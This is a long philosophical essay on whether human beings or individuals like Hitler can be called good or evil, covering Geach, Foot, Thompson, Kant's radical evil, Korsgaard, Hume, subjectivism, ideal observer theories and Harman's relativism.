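The modern Aristotelian argument begins with grammar. In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach distinguished two sorts of adjective. Some, like "red", can be checked separately from the noun. If I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, then between us we know that it is a red car. Others, which Geach called attributive, can't be separated in this way. A big flea is a small animal, because how large a thing must be to count as big depends on what kind of thing it is. Geach argued that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. My friend and I could not find out that the object is a good car by having one of us establish that it is good and the other that it is a car.

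On this view, a thing is good or bad only as a thing of some kind, and the noun for that kind supplies the standard. Geach thought that we use a name properly only if we know what kind of thing it names, so "Hitler was bad" means that he was a bad man. Nouns such as "event" are too empty to supply a standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted divine worship, but Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a bad event. "Humanity as a whole is morally bad" has a similar problem, because it is not obvious what humanity is supposed to be a bad example of.

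Nieswandt (2018) explains in *Peter Geach's Ethics* that Geach used this point about grammar against both non-natural realism and expressivism. Moore had assumed that "good" names a single property, and his open question argument led him to conclude that this property was not natural. Geach saw no reason to expect everything good to meet a single condition. We can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, but each number has a definite square, and "the square of" is not ambiguous. Similarly, good knives and good stomachs have little in common, but anyone who knows what a knife is knows roughly what makes one good.

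Geach may have gone too far in saying that "good" and "bad" are *always* attributive. An effective nerve gas is a good nerve gas, but it also seems to be a bad thing, and Geach considers "thing" too empty a noun to supply a standard. He could reply that the gas is bad for the people who breathe it. His argument requires only the weaker claim that "good man" works like "good knife".

R. M. Hare attacked that claim in a reply published in 1957. Hare, who thought we use "good" mainly to commend, pointed out that "knife" is a functional word. To understand it fully, we have to know what knives are for, and that gives us a standard for judging them. "Man" is not a functional word, at least when we are making moral judgments. We can tell who is a man without knowing what a man is for, and two people who agree on who is a man can admire opposite kinds of men without either misunderstanding the word.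 If Hare is right, the word "man" in "Hitler was a bad man" identifies the kind of thing Hitler was without giving us a standard for judging him.

Geach admitted that it was much harder to get from "man" to "good man" than from "knife" to "good knife". But he thought that everyone must care about good human action, because nobody can avoid choosing how to act, whereas only tennis players must care about good tennis strokes. This explains why a standard for human action would matter to everyone if there were one, but it doesn't show that the word "human" contains such a standard. Geach did not try to say what the standard was.

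### How a kind of creature lives

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson tried to fill this gap by looking at plants and animals. An oak has no purpose, so "oak", like "man", is not a functional word. Yet an oak with weak roots is defective, so the standard for living things must come from something other than a purpose.

In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson (2007) imagines a jellyfish expert who finds a tiny specimen with short tentacles and too many mouths. She takes it for a deformed member of a familiar species. Then she finds that this reef and another many miles away are full of them. She has discovered a new species, which she names the umbrella jelly, and her first specimen turns out to have been fairly healthy. The animal has not changed, but a different standard applies to it because it belongs to a different species from the one she assumed.

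She then writes a description of how the species lives, with statements such as "the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles". Thompson calls these natural historical judgments. They are about the kind, and they are not statistics. The average umbrella jelly probably has fewer than 144 tentacles, because some have lost a few. "The egg develops into a polyp and then into an adult" is true even though hardly any eggs do so, and if many did, jellyfish would soon clog the seas. Yet the statements do provide a norm for individuals:

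1. The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles.
2. This umbrella jelly has 137.
3. So this one is defective in that respect.

Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) adds that only features with a function in the creature's life supply norms. In plants and animals, that means helping the creature to develop, maintain itself or reproduce. Millum's *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* (2006) explains this restriction before criticising Foot. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective.

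Foot applied the same method to the human will. A wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt has something wrong with it, because wolves live by hunting together. Human beings live by relying on one another, often without any way to force each other to act, so they need practices such as promising. A person who breaks promises for convenience therefore has a defective will. Breaking a particular promise might do no harm, but keeping promises is still good in human beings, just as swiftness is good in deer even though a swift deer sometimes reaches the trap first. In one of Foot's examples, a servant agreed to work for an explorer on condition that the explorer never photograph him. The explorer was tempted to take a picture while the man slept, when nobody would have known, but he kept his word.

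By this standard "Hitler was evil" is true, because he lacked the justice and pity that human beings need to live together. Critics object that this account turns wickedness into a kind of illness. Thompson answers that injustice and blindness are both natural defects, but very different ones, because injustice is a defect in the power to act for reasons.

Foot's method does not guarantee that most people have the virtues that human beings need, so "Most people are morally bad" could also be true. A norm for a species need not fit most of its members. Most jellyfish eggs never become adult jellyfish, and many adult humans do not have 32 teeth, although the human being has 32.

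The claim that human beings are evil by nature raises a different problem. If the human way of life sets the standard, a feature that really belongs to it cannot count as a defect. Thompson compares a life form to a language. However many people speak bad English, English itself cannot be bad English. Aristotelians can perhaps imagine a life form in which something has gone wrong, such as a creature that needs to live in groups but characteristically cannot stand company. But they cannot condemn the human form just because people who live by it are greedy or violent.

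Condemning it on those grounds would require a standard that also applied to other reasoning creatures, and Thompson doubts that we have one. He thinks we don't know what counts as a good reason for a Martian to act, just as we don't know what counts as good eyesight for one. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles argues that justice is a mere convention that restrains the strong. Thompson allows that Callicles might be right about Martians even though he is wrong about us. The standard is objective, in that people could all be mistaken about it, but it applies only to human beings.

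### Evolution and the flattering facts

Millum objects that Foot has the wrong idea of a function. He prefers an evolutionary account, on which the function of a feature is whatever it did in the past that explains why it exists now. Sparrows have mottled plumage because it hid their ancestors from predators, so its function is camouflage. Biologists can test such claims, for instance whether stags have antlers to fight predators or to fight one another. Millum complains that Foot and Thompson do not explain how anyone could settle such a question.

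He then asks how virtuous a well-functioning human being would be. Deer could be faster than they are, but longer legs and less fat have disadvantages, so natural selection tends to produce deer that are only fairly fast. Honesty has disadvantages too. If two people farm together, each does best by leaving the work to the other, but if both do this they go hungry. A good strategy is to cooperate with people who cooperate, and to cheat when nobody will find out or when you will never meet the other person again. This brings gains from cheating that someone who always keeps promises would miss, without losing the benefits of trust, as someone who never keeps them would. Millum concludes that the well-functioning human being is somewhere between virtue and vice. If we followed Foot's method, we would then have to criticise people for being kind to strangers or for failing to exploit the vulnerable.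 He thinks this is absurd, and that calling someone morally good must therefore be a different kind of judgment from calling an animal healthy.

But the argument does not show that human nature is evil. If natural selection sets the standard, a moderately dishonest person is what a human being should be, and both Hitler and a saint are defective. Human nature still meets its own standard, but that standard is no longer moral. Millum would need a moral standard from somewhere else to call our moderate dishonesty evil.

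Foot had already rejected the evolutionary account, because calling a feature an adaptation describes the history of the species, and she was interested in what the feature does in the creature's life now. Millum replies that if the two accounts pick out the same features, her position is no better. But in human beings they might not. Foot thought that a choice to remain childless is not necessarily defective, because the human good includes more than survival and reproduction. This is plausible, and it answers Millum, but it makes Foot's comparison between people and deer less useful. We can find out what deer need without first deciding what a good life for a deer is, but we probably cannot do the same for people.

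A related charge is that Foot selects the flattering facts about human beings. People keep promises and look after their children, but they also humiliate the weak and kill outsiders for their land, and have done so in many times and places. Foot treats the first kind of behavior as part of how human beings live and the second as a failure to live that way. Since natural historical judgments need not be true of most individuals, counting how many people behave badly cannot prove her wrong. But a cynic could use the same method to say that human beings are loyal to their own group and prey on others, and that people who are kind to strangers are defective.

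Foot can answer that only features with a function count, and that cruelty has none. Cruelty for fun may have no function, but robbing the neighbours has often helped the robbers to survive and raise children. She can add that people need to be able to trust one another, as the servant trusted the explorer. But members of a gang can be scrupulously honest with one another. Levy (2009), in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, allows that Foot may have described some sort of goodness, but denies that it supports the traditional virtues or her theory of what people have reason to do.

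Thompson, more radically, thinks Foot's critics are wrong to assume that everything we know about human beings comes from observing them. I don't have to watch myself to know that I am hungry, or that I am taking a camera upstairs to put it away. Since only certain kinds of creature can be hungry or act intentionally, I also know, without observation, something about the kind of creature I am. Thompson suggests that we might know in a similar way that justice is part of reasoning well as a human being, knowledge that a Martian would lack even after studying every war in our history.

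If so, the facts Foot needs are not biological, and the objection that she picked the wrong biological facts fails. But then we cannot use human nature as independent evidence that justice is good, because, as Thompson concedes, we can judge which practical thoughts are characteristic of human beings only by using the practical judgments we already accept. Callicles could say that he too knows human nature from the inside, and that it gives us reason to reject justice. Someone who already values justice may reasonably think he is wrong, but the method does little to show that he is. It also makes "human beings are good by nature" a rather uninformative claim, much as Mencius's claim about pity would be if he counted only those who feel pity as people.

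### Kant on putting self-love first

Kant thought that the moral law applies to every rational being, human or not, so its content cannot depend on what human beings are like. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he tells us to act only on maxims that we could will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, such as "when I am short of money, I will borrow some and falsely promise to repay it". Since this standard doesn't come from human nature, human nature can fail to meet it.

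In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant argues that it does fail. He thinks that everyone has a propensity to put self-love before the moral law, and he calls this propensity radical evil because it lies at the root of our choices. Self-love here means making one's own happiness, or the satisfaction of one's desires, the reason for acting. A propensity is a readiness to acquire a desire, like that of someone who has never tasted alcohol but will crave it after the first drink.

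Kant does not think that human beings are wholly corrupt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the concept of evil explains that he wants to show how people can be free and inclined by nature towards both good and evil. He holds that hunger, sexual desire and the wish to be happy are not bad in themselves, and that no one loses all respect for the moral law. In his view, people are evil because of how they rank the law and their desires when they choose.

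Kant distinguishes three grades of evil. Suppose three people each find a lost wallet. The first is frail. She sincerely decides to return it because that is right, but then gives in to temptation and keeps the money. The second is impure. He returns it partly because that is right and partly because he hopes for a reward. The third is perverse, or wicked. She returns it because honesty is good for her reputation, and would keep it if honesty did not benefit her.

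Kant thinks the impure person is more corrupt than the frail person, and the perverse person more corrupt still, although only the frail person does anything wrong. Frailty is less bad than impurity because the frail person at least tries to act for the right reason. Kant would call the perverse person evil even if she never broke a moral rule.

It takes only one mistake in ranking to make a person evil, because of the following argument:

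1. Every human being is moved by both the moral law and self-love, and cannot get rid of either.
2. The two can conflict, so nobody can put both of them first.
3. A person who pursues happiness only on condition that the law allows it is good, and a person who obeys the law only on condition that it suits her happiness is evil.
4. So every human being is either good or evil.

Good and evil people therefore have the same two incentives and differ only in which one they make a condition for acting on the other. For Kant, evil consists in choosing not to resist desires that tempt us to do wrong. Anderson-Gold and Muchnik (2010), in *Kant's Anatomy of Evil*, emphasise that he does not blame evil on desires being too strong for us.

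The third step may seem to leave out most of the people we know. A man might be strictly honest about money but thoroughly selfish about everything else, and so have no overall ranking. Kant could reply that the moral law allows no exceptions, so a man who obeys it only in the matters he has chosen has made his obedience conditional. This reply saves the conclusion, but it makes it extremely hard to be good and very easy to be evil. As the encyclopedia entry notes, Kant treats any will that is not fully good as evil. He is using "evil" in the broad sense, so an ordinary selfish person is evil by his standard without being anything like Hitler.

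### Why everyone?

The argument so far allows that many people might be good, but Kant says that even the best have a propensity to evil. He says this needs no formal proof because experience supplies so many examples. He mentions massacres reported by European travellers, the secret falseness in close friendships, people's tendency to hate those they are indebted to, and the way states treat one another. He also quotes a politician's remark that every man has his price, and leaves readers to decide whether it is true.

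These examples cannot prove Kant's claim. He held that we cannot observe anyone's maxims, including our own, so a wicked act is not conclusive evidence of a wicked ranking. And no number of bad people could show that even the best people have a propensity to evil. Anderson-Gold and Muchnik list this universal propensity as one of the three assumptions underlying Kant's theory of evil, and call all three "ripe for dispute".

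Some interpreters think that Kant had, or needed, an a priori proof, one that does not rely on experience. Henry Allison offers one in *Kant's Theory of Freedom* (1990). Creatures with a natural propensity to good would put the moral law first of their own accord and would not experience it as a command. Human beings have needs and desires that can conflict with the law, and do experience it as a command, so they lack that propensity. Since Kant thinks there is no neutral option, they must have a propensity to evil.

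Allison's argument would cover everyone, but it seems to prove too little. It shows only that human beings can be tempted to put self-love first, whereas Kant's claim that they are evil requires that they have actually done so. A person who felt the pull of self-love and always resisted it would still experience the moral law as a command.

Pablo Muchnik defends a different proof in his chapter of *Kant's Anatomy of Evil*. He separates the evil disposition of an individual from the propensity to evil, which he attributes to the species. These are different kinds of failure because the species has the collective task of building a community in which people support one another's moral efforts. This distinction makes it easier to see how the species could be evil while individuals vary. But it also makes "human beings are evil by nature" sound more like a claim about humanity as a whole than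 about each of us.

Allen Wood and others base the universal claim on human social life instead. Kant wrote elsewhere of our "unsociable sociability", meaning that we need other people's company but also want to be superior to them. In a later part of the *Religion*, he says that a human being's natural needs are modest, and that envy, greed and the desire for power arise in him as soon as he is among other people, even if they are not wicked and set no bad example. On this reading, radical evil is close to what Xunzi described, except that Kant blames people's comparisons with one another more than scarcity.

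The social reading makes Kant's thesis easier to believe, and it fits his remark that we cannot deduce that human beings are evil from the mere concept of a human being. But a thesis based on what people are like in society is open to exceptions, and Kant allows none. It is also unclear why the presence of rivals should make anyone choose badly. If people among rivals are still free to put the moral law first, some presumably do, and if they are not free to, they are not to blame for choosing badly.

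The two readings suggest different remedies. If we are evil just because we are finite creatures with desires, we can only keep struggling, but if rivalry makes us evil, we might become better by changing how we live together. In the same volume, Philip Rossi takes Kant to mean that the best defence against evil is human solidarity, which would require a drastic change in social practices.

### Responsibility and the honest shopkeeper

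Kant insists that we are to blame for our propensity to evil. He rejects Augustine's explanation, calling inheritance from our first parents the most unsuitable way to think about how moral evil spread. He thinks each of us has freely adopted the maxim of putting self-love first. This maxim lies behind every choice we make, however early in life, so adopting it was not an event in time. When he calls the propensity innate, he means only that we cannot trace it to a moment when we acquired it. He also says we cannot get rid of it by our own powers.

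The philosopher Richard Bernstein objects that these claims are incompatible. He argues that if the propensity is in us originally and we cannot remove it, we cannot be responsible for it. Kant's defenders can point out that he distinguishes removing the propensity from overcoming it. Someone who will always crave alcohol may still be responsible for each drink. This is a good answer to the worry that Kant leaves us no way to act well, but Bernstein asks how we can be guilty of having the propensity at all.

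Kant has only the free choice outside time to rely on for that, and such a choice is very hard to make sense of. Even if we accept it, it seems an astonishing coincidence that every human being chose the same way. A common cause would explain this, but then the choice would no longer seem free. Augustine could at least say that everyone was present when Adam sinned. Kant admits that we cannot explain why anyone makes this choice, because a full explanation would give a good reason for it, and there is no good reason to do wrong.

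Paul Formosa defends a more modest lesson, that even the best of us can revert to evil and so must always be vigilant. Patrick Frierson, another contributor to Anderson-Gold and Muchnik's volume, argues that Kant's pessimism stops us from making excuses. When people blame their wrongdoing on ignorance or difficult circumstances, Kant suspects them of flattering themselves. Both points are sensible, and neither depends on our being guilty from birth. Frierson also notes that Kant hoped for endless moral progress but thought we would need God's help to achieve it. People therefore seem to need God to meet Kant's standard, even though the standard does not come from him.

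Claudia Card and many other recent philosophers make a different complaint, that Kant's standard doesn't distinguish evil from lesser moral faults. In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. The shopkeeper puts self-love first, and so does a sadist who tortures people for pleasure, so by Kant's standard their wills are equally evil. Most of us would say that the torturer is evil and that the shopkeeper merely lacks a certain kind of goodness.

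The encyclopedia entry on the concept of evil cites several attempts to answer this. One possible answer is that two people can make the same basic mistake without being equally bad in every way. Kant can say that torture is a far graver wrong than self-interested honesty, and elsewhere he lists malice, envy and ingratitude as vices of hatred. He can also point out that the shopkeeper is honest only as long as honesty pays, so we may be giving him credit for his good luck. But luck doesn't explain the whole difference, because most shopkeepers would not torture a customer for any amount of money. The idea would sicken them. Kant would attribute this to temperament and give them no moral credit for it, and his critics object to the standard for that reason.

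Wood thinks that Kant was right not to offer a special theory of monsters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on kinds and origins of evil quotes his warning that dwelling on extreme cases may just be a way of indulging our resentment. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what made Hitler worse than other selfish people. Kant can say that Hitler's acts and his more specific maxims were much worse, but not that Hitler's will was evil in a way that most people's wills are not.

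Kant also denies that human beings ever do wrong simply because it is wrong. He thinks only a devil could do this, since our only incentives are the moral law and self-love. Augustine believed that he stole pears as a boy for the sake of the sin itself. The entry on kinds and origins of evil mentions serial killers who openly call what they did evil. Kant could say that they were after excitement or a feeling of power, which would count as self-love. It is harder to say this of fanatics who willingly die for a murderous cause, unless self-love includes acting on any desire. But then self-love no longer means selfishness, and the claim that everyone is inclined to put it first is a weaker accusation than it sounds.

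### Korsgaard: a standard from the agent's point of view

Kant's standard seems to require a fact that the moral law binds us, which raises the question of what sort of fact that is. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the best-known modern defence of Kantian constructivism, Christine Korsgaard tries to do without such a fact by starting from the standpoint of anyone who has to decide what to do. She complains that realists do not answer the question that matters most to a person tempted to do wrong. If he asks why he must keep his promise, they can tell him it is a fact that he must, but he was asking why that fact should guide him.

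Her own answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
2. They get reasons from their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being someone's mother or a doctor.
3. Anyone can give up a particular identity, but nobody can do without identities altogether, because reflective creatures need reasons to act.
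4. So anyone who treats any identity as a source of reasons must also value being a reflective creature, which Korsgaard calls our humanity.
5. Reasons are not private, so she must value humanity in other people as well.

If this argument works, Hitler was committed to valuing the humanity of the people he murdered simply because he acted for reasons. He would have had this commitment even if he did not recognise it, and even if no moral fact existed before anyone began to deliberate.

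The last two steps are the weakest. G. A. Cohen, in a commentary published with Korsgaard's lectures, imagines a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. His identity seems to give him reasons to do terrible things. Korsgaard accepts that it gives him real obligations, but argues that if he reflected long enough, he would find a deeper obligation to give up being a Mafioso. It is not clear that he would. He might value his own capacity for reflection and see no reason to value a stranger's. Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public is supposed to rule this out. I can understand that your pain gives you a reason to want it to stop, but she needs a further argument to show that it gives me one. Sharon Street, another constructivist, agrees that values depend on the standpoint of agents but thinks an agent could be fully consistent and still immoral.

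Korsgaard's later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) takes a different approach, which resembles Geach's. A house is for shelter, so one that lets in the rain is bad by a standard that comes with being a house. Korsgaard thinks action also has a function, which is to unify a person as the author of what she does. "Man" may not be a functional word, as Hare said, but on her view "agent" is. She argues that people can unify themselves only by following Kant's principle, and that someone who simply follows her desires lets them control her.

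David Enoch objects that a wrongdoer might not care whether he counts as an agent. He could be content to be a "shmagent", someone who is very like an agent but does not aim to unify himself. Korsgaard can reply that nobody can decline to be an agent, since declining is itself something one does for a reason. But a person who cannot stop being an agent may still have no reason to be a good one, just as many people are stuck in jobs whose standards mean nothing to them.

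Hitler is also a difficult case for this theory. He pursued some of his aims consistently for decades, so it is strange to say that his fault was a lack of unity. If he did fail to unify himself, it is less clear that his orders were fully his own, yet we hold him responsible for them because we think they were. Korsgaard replies that defective actions are still actions, just as a leaky house is still a house. But a structure that gave no shelter at all would not be a house, and a creature that never met her standard to any degree would not be acting. On her version of Kant's standard, then, human beings could all be bad agents, but not wholly bad ones.

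## Subjectivism and relativism: people are good or evil by someone's lights

Korsgaard hoped to show that everyone who acts for reasons is committed to the same moral standard. Subjectivists and relativists doubt that any standard applies so widely. They think claims about good and evil are true because of people's attitudes or the rules that some group accepts. Most modern versions of these views draw partly on David Hume, who was mainly interested in how we judge people's characters.

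### Hume on vice

In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume asks his readers to look for the vice in a wilful murder. He thinks that however closely we examine the case, we find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. We find the vice when we look into ourselves and notice our disapproval. For Hume, to call a character vicious is to say that, given our nature, we have "a feeling or sentiment of blame from the contemplation of it". He compares vice to colour and heat, which the science of his day treated as perceptions in the mind rather than qualities of objects.

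Hume also argues that vice can't be a relation that reason alone could discover. In his example, an oak drops a seed, and the sapling eventually overtops and kills the parent tree. The sapling has the same relation to its parent as a murderer has to the parent he kills, since each destroys what gave it life, but nobody blames the sapling. If someone objects that the sapling did not choose to kill, Hume replies that the murderer's will is only a different cause of the same relation.

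Neither of Hume's arguments is as strong as he thought. A realist can say that the decisive difference is that the murderer chose to kill and knew whom he was killing. Sturgeon would add that the murderer's vice consists in his passions and motives, so we found the vice when we found them. Hume does make it plausible that someone who listed every motive correctly and felt nothing would be missing something, but he needs a further argument to show that it is a feeling rather than a fact.

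Hume's account of how we judge people is better than his arguments about murder and trees. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later chapter of the same book, he treats an action as virtuous or vicious only as a sign of some lasting quality of mind. He adds that a character keeps its merit even when bad luck prevents it from doing any good: "Virtue in rags is still virtue". The same is presumably true of vice. If Hitler had remained a painter in Vienna but had developed the same hatreds, he would have been about as vicious as he was.

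Feelings vary with distance, which seems a serious problem for this account. We sympathise more with our neighbours than with strangers, yet we think the same qualities virtuous in China as in England. Hume answers that we correct for our position, as we do when a beautiful face makes less impression at twenty paces. A faithful servant may inspire warmer feelings than Marcus Brutus, whom we know only from history, but we don't conclude that the servant has the better character, because we know we would admire Brutus more if we were as close to him. We judge character from the point of view of the people it affects, so Hitler's kindness to his secretaries counts for very little, whether the person judging him is Polish or Peruvian. Hume admits that we sometimes correct only our language and not our feelings.

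It is hard to say what Hume's view implies about the truth of "Hitler was evil". He says we mean that we have a feeling of blame, which seems to make each speaker report on himself. But he also describes a common point of view, and then the standard seems to be what anyone would feel from there. These two readings have very different prospects. *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions heated debate about what he intended. Jason Kawall notes that some philosophers have treated him as an ideal observer theorist, someone who identifies right and wrong with the reactions of an imaginary perfect judge.

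### Two people who disagree about Hitler

On the simplest form of subjectivism, "Hitler was evil" means "I disapprove of Hitler". Suppose Anna says Hitler was evil, and Karl, an unrepentant Nazi, says he was not. They seem to contradict each other, but on this theory Anna has reported only that she disapproves of Hitler, and Karl only that he doesn't. Each could accept what the other said without changing their own view.

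Simple subjectivism makes agreement equally puzzling. *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* draws on the philosopher Robert Streiffer's objections to appraiser relativism, the view that whether an act is wrong depends on the moral views of whoever is judging it. One of those objections also applies to simple subjectivism. If Maria answers Anna with "That's true, Hitler was evil", we take "Hitler was evil" to spell out what "That's true" refers to. But according to simple subjectivism, "That's true" is about Anna's feelings and "Hitler was evil" is about Maria's.

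Karl also cannot be wrong as long as he is sincere. He might deceive himself about his own feelings, but that is not the mistake we want to accuse him of. If he learned what happened at Treblinka and changed his mind, he would have to say that he was right both before and after.

The truth of "Hitler was evil" would also change with the speaker's mood. Anna might be too tired or depressed one evening to feel anything about Hitler, and the sentence would then be false if she said it. A subjectivist can avoid this by counting settled attitudes instead of passing feelings. But settled attitudes change too. If Anna became a convinced Nazi, the sentence would become false for her, even though what Hitler did had not changed.

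A subjectivist may reply that Anna and Karl disagree in attitude, as two people do when one wants the window open and the other wants it shut. They do, but this fits badly with the idea that they are reporting their attitudes. According to Harman's *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Charles Stevenson took such cases as evidence for the expressivist view that moral judgments express attitudes rather than beliefs.

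Relativists often replace "I" with "my society". Anna's moods then don't matter, and two members of one society can contradict each other. But a German who called Hitler evil in 1940 would have been wrong if most of his society admired Hitler, and Karl would be right if he came from a country of convinced Nazis.

The philosopher David Wong tries to explain why Anna and Karl nevertheless seem to contradict each other. He argues that people who share a culture mostly share its values, so they usually mean the same thing by the same moral sentence, and we wrongly assume that people from different cultures do too. Streiffer has two replies. First, Wong's own examples of disputes that reason cannot resolve, such as abortion and taxes, divide people within one society and even one family. Second, when we think something is impossible, a single clear counterexample usually changes our minds. "Dogs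 dogs fight fight" looks like nonsense until someone explains that it means "dogs that other dogs fight also fight." But Anna and Karl still seem to contradict each other, however much we learn about Karl's upbringing.

Streiffer's replies are good evidence about what people now mean by moral terms, but they are less effective against a relativist who wants to change that meaning. Harman allows that ordinary moral talk may presuppose principles that bind everyone alike. He thinks that if this presupposition is false, we should revise our moral talk rather than abandon it, as Einstein revised the use of "mass" and "simultaneous".

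### Better-informed judges

Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) holds that moral questions are settled by the reactions of an ideal observer rather than those of actual people. On Firth's theory, Hitler was evil if any ideal observer would react to him with the right kind of disapproval. According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, an ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine every experience, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. The facts must be non-moral because an observer who already knew that Hitler was evil could not be used to define evil.

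This theory answers all three objections to the simple version. Anna and Karl are now talking about the reactions of the same imaginary judge, so they contradict each other. Karl can be sincere and wrong, perhaps because he believes in a Jewish conspiracy that never existed and has never tried to imagine arriving at Auschwitz. Neither his mood nor Anna's makes any difference. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) attributes this to the standard being the same for every speaker and concerning how an observer would react, not how anyone actually does.

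Firth has to assume that all ideal observers would react alike. But two observers might both know everything and favour nobody, yet one might be severe and the other forgiving. This difference probably doesn't affect the judgement that Hitler was evil. It could easily affect the claim that most people are morally bad, since the severe observer might condemn ordinary selfishness and the forgiving one might not. On Firth's account, that claim is not true if even one possible ideal observer would not condemn most people.

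The list of traits is also open to dispute. A sufficiently dispassionate observer might contemplate Treblinka with mild curiosity. We could add compassion to the list, but then we would get the verdict we want by giving the observer our own moral standard. Firth relies on the observer being otherwise normal, which presumably includes normal human sympathy, so his standard may depend more on human nature than it seems to. Karl can also object to impartiality, because he never thought that Germans should be impartial between themselves and Jews. Firth can plausibly answer that a moral judgment just is an impartial one, but Karl could still ask why he should care about morality in that sense.

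Another objection is that nobody can imagine being omniscient, so nobody can tell how an ideal observer would react. This seems less serious, because we can still learn more facts, imagine other people's lives more fully and set aside our own interests, which are sensible ways to judge people on almost any theory.

Richard Brandt once proposed a first-person version, which Harman uses to show that such theories can still be relativistic. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), Brandt suggested that "it would be wrong to do X" means that if I were normal, impartial and fully informed, I would feel obligated not to do X. On this view, a speaker can be sincerely mistaken, and passing moods don't count. But each speaker is talking about an improved version of themselves. If the improved Anna and the improved Karl would still feel differently about Hitler, Anna and Karl may both be right. Brandt later abandoned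 the suggestion.

In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis argues that something is a value if "we", rather than "I", would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. Valuing something, in his account, means wanting to want it. Lewis was writing about what is valuable, not about wicked people, but his theory is easy to extend to them. On this extended view, Hitler was evil if we would be disposed to abhor a character like his once we had fully imagined it and what it did to people.

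Whether Karl is wrong about Hitler then depends on who "we" are. Lewis was inclined to include the speaker and anyone with similar dispositions. If Karl would be horrified after imagining the gas chambers properly, he is one of us, and he is wrong. If he would still approve, he isn't one of us, and he and Anna mean different things by their words. They may not know which is the case. Lewis can therefore explain how Karl could be mistaken, but he cannot guarantee that Karl is.

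Lewis's standard also depends on what human beings are like. If we had been disposed to love cruelty, cruelty would apparently have been good. This is very close to the case of universal approval that realists use against subjectivism. One common repair is to tie the standard to the dispositions we actually have, so that cruelty is still bad in an imaginary world whose inhabitants love it. Lewis thought this only made the worry harder to express, since the inhabitants could tie their own word "bad" to their own dispositions and condemn our kindness. He admitted that such values fall short of what many people hope for, but he thought they came close enough to be called values.

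### Harman on "ought" and "evil"

Gilbert Harman, whose doubts about moral explanation Sturgeon tried to answer, also gave one of the best-known defences of relativism in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975). He calls his relativism "a soberly logical thesis". Just as a dog can be large for a chihuahua but small for a dog, Harman thinks it can be wrong of someone to do something only in relation to an agreement. People have an agreement, in his sense, if each of them intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too, even if they have never discussed it.

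He applies this only to what he calls inner judgments, which say that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. An inner judgment implies that the agent has reasons to act in a certain way. The speaker endorses those reasons and assumes that the audience does too. "He is evil" and "that institution is unjust" are not inner judgments.

Harman gives the moral "ought" four parts: an agent, a type of act, the considerations that bear on it, and a set of motivating attitudes. Saying that someone ought to keep a promise means, roughly, that he has most reason to keep it, given his attitudes and those considerations. We seldom mention the attitudes because we usually share them. A speaker who doesn't share them may mention them, as when someone says, "As a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek", but intends to hit back himself.

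In Harman's main example, a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated has learned from childhood to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His job is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt, and moral arguments would only amuse him. Harman thinks it would misuse language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, since that implies that our moral considerations have some weight with him. We can still call him a criminal and send the police after him. We can also say that such murders ought not to happen, because this use of "ought" evaluates a situation and doesn't imply that the killer has a reason to refrain.

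He thinks the same of Hitler. It sounds odd, and somehow too weak, to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews. The explanation runs as follows:

1. If it is in order to say that Hitler ought not to have given the order, then he had a reason not to give it.
2. A person's reasons come from his own goals, desires and intentions.
3. Nothing of that kind in Hitler counted against giving the order.
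4. So it is not in order to say that he ought not to have given it.

Harman describes people like Hitler as "beyond the motivational reach of the relevant moral considerations". He thinks we can still call Hitler evil, because this doesn't imply that Hitler had any reason to act differently. Harman even thinks that calling a man evil for what he did implies that the reasons we would endorse were not reasons for him. As a contrast, he imagines Stalin as an admirer might, murdering millions in great anguish because he thought the alternative was worse. It sounds much less odd to say that this Stalin ought not to have done it than to say the same of Hitler.

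Harman assumes the second step without arguing for it, and he says he is setting aside Kant's view that reason itself can motivate people. Anyone persuaded by Korsgaard will therefore reject the argument at that step. But Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, in its account of what is odd about the judgments.

Loren Lomasky agrees that some inner judgments make no sense. We can't say that a car ought not to have hit a pedestrian, or that a man ought not to have stroked a small boy's hair if brain damage prevents him from understanding that he might frighten the child. But if someone told the gangster, "You ought to kill Ortcutt, so go and get it over with", he would understand and might be encouraged. Lomasky argues that if this remark makes sense, so does its denial. Harman could reply that the remark makes sense because it appeals to the gangster's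 own code, and that its denial, taken the same way, is merely false. Lomasky thinks this reply assumes the relativism Harman is trying to establish.

In Lomasky's other example, which is better, you are talking to an earnest Kantian who hates murder but worries that the gangster has promised to kill Ortcutt, and that promises should not be broken. You tell the Kantian, "He ought not to kill Ortcutt." This is a sensible thing to say, although it is about the same unreachable man. If it is all right to say it about the gangster, the only trouble with saying it to the gangster is that it is pointless.

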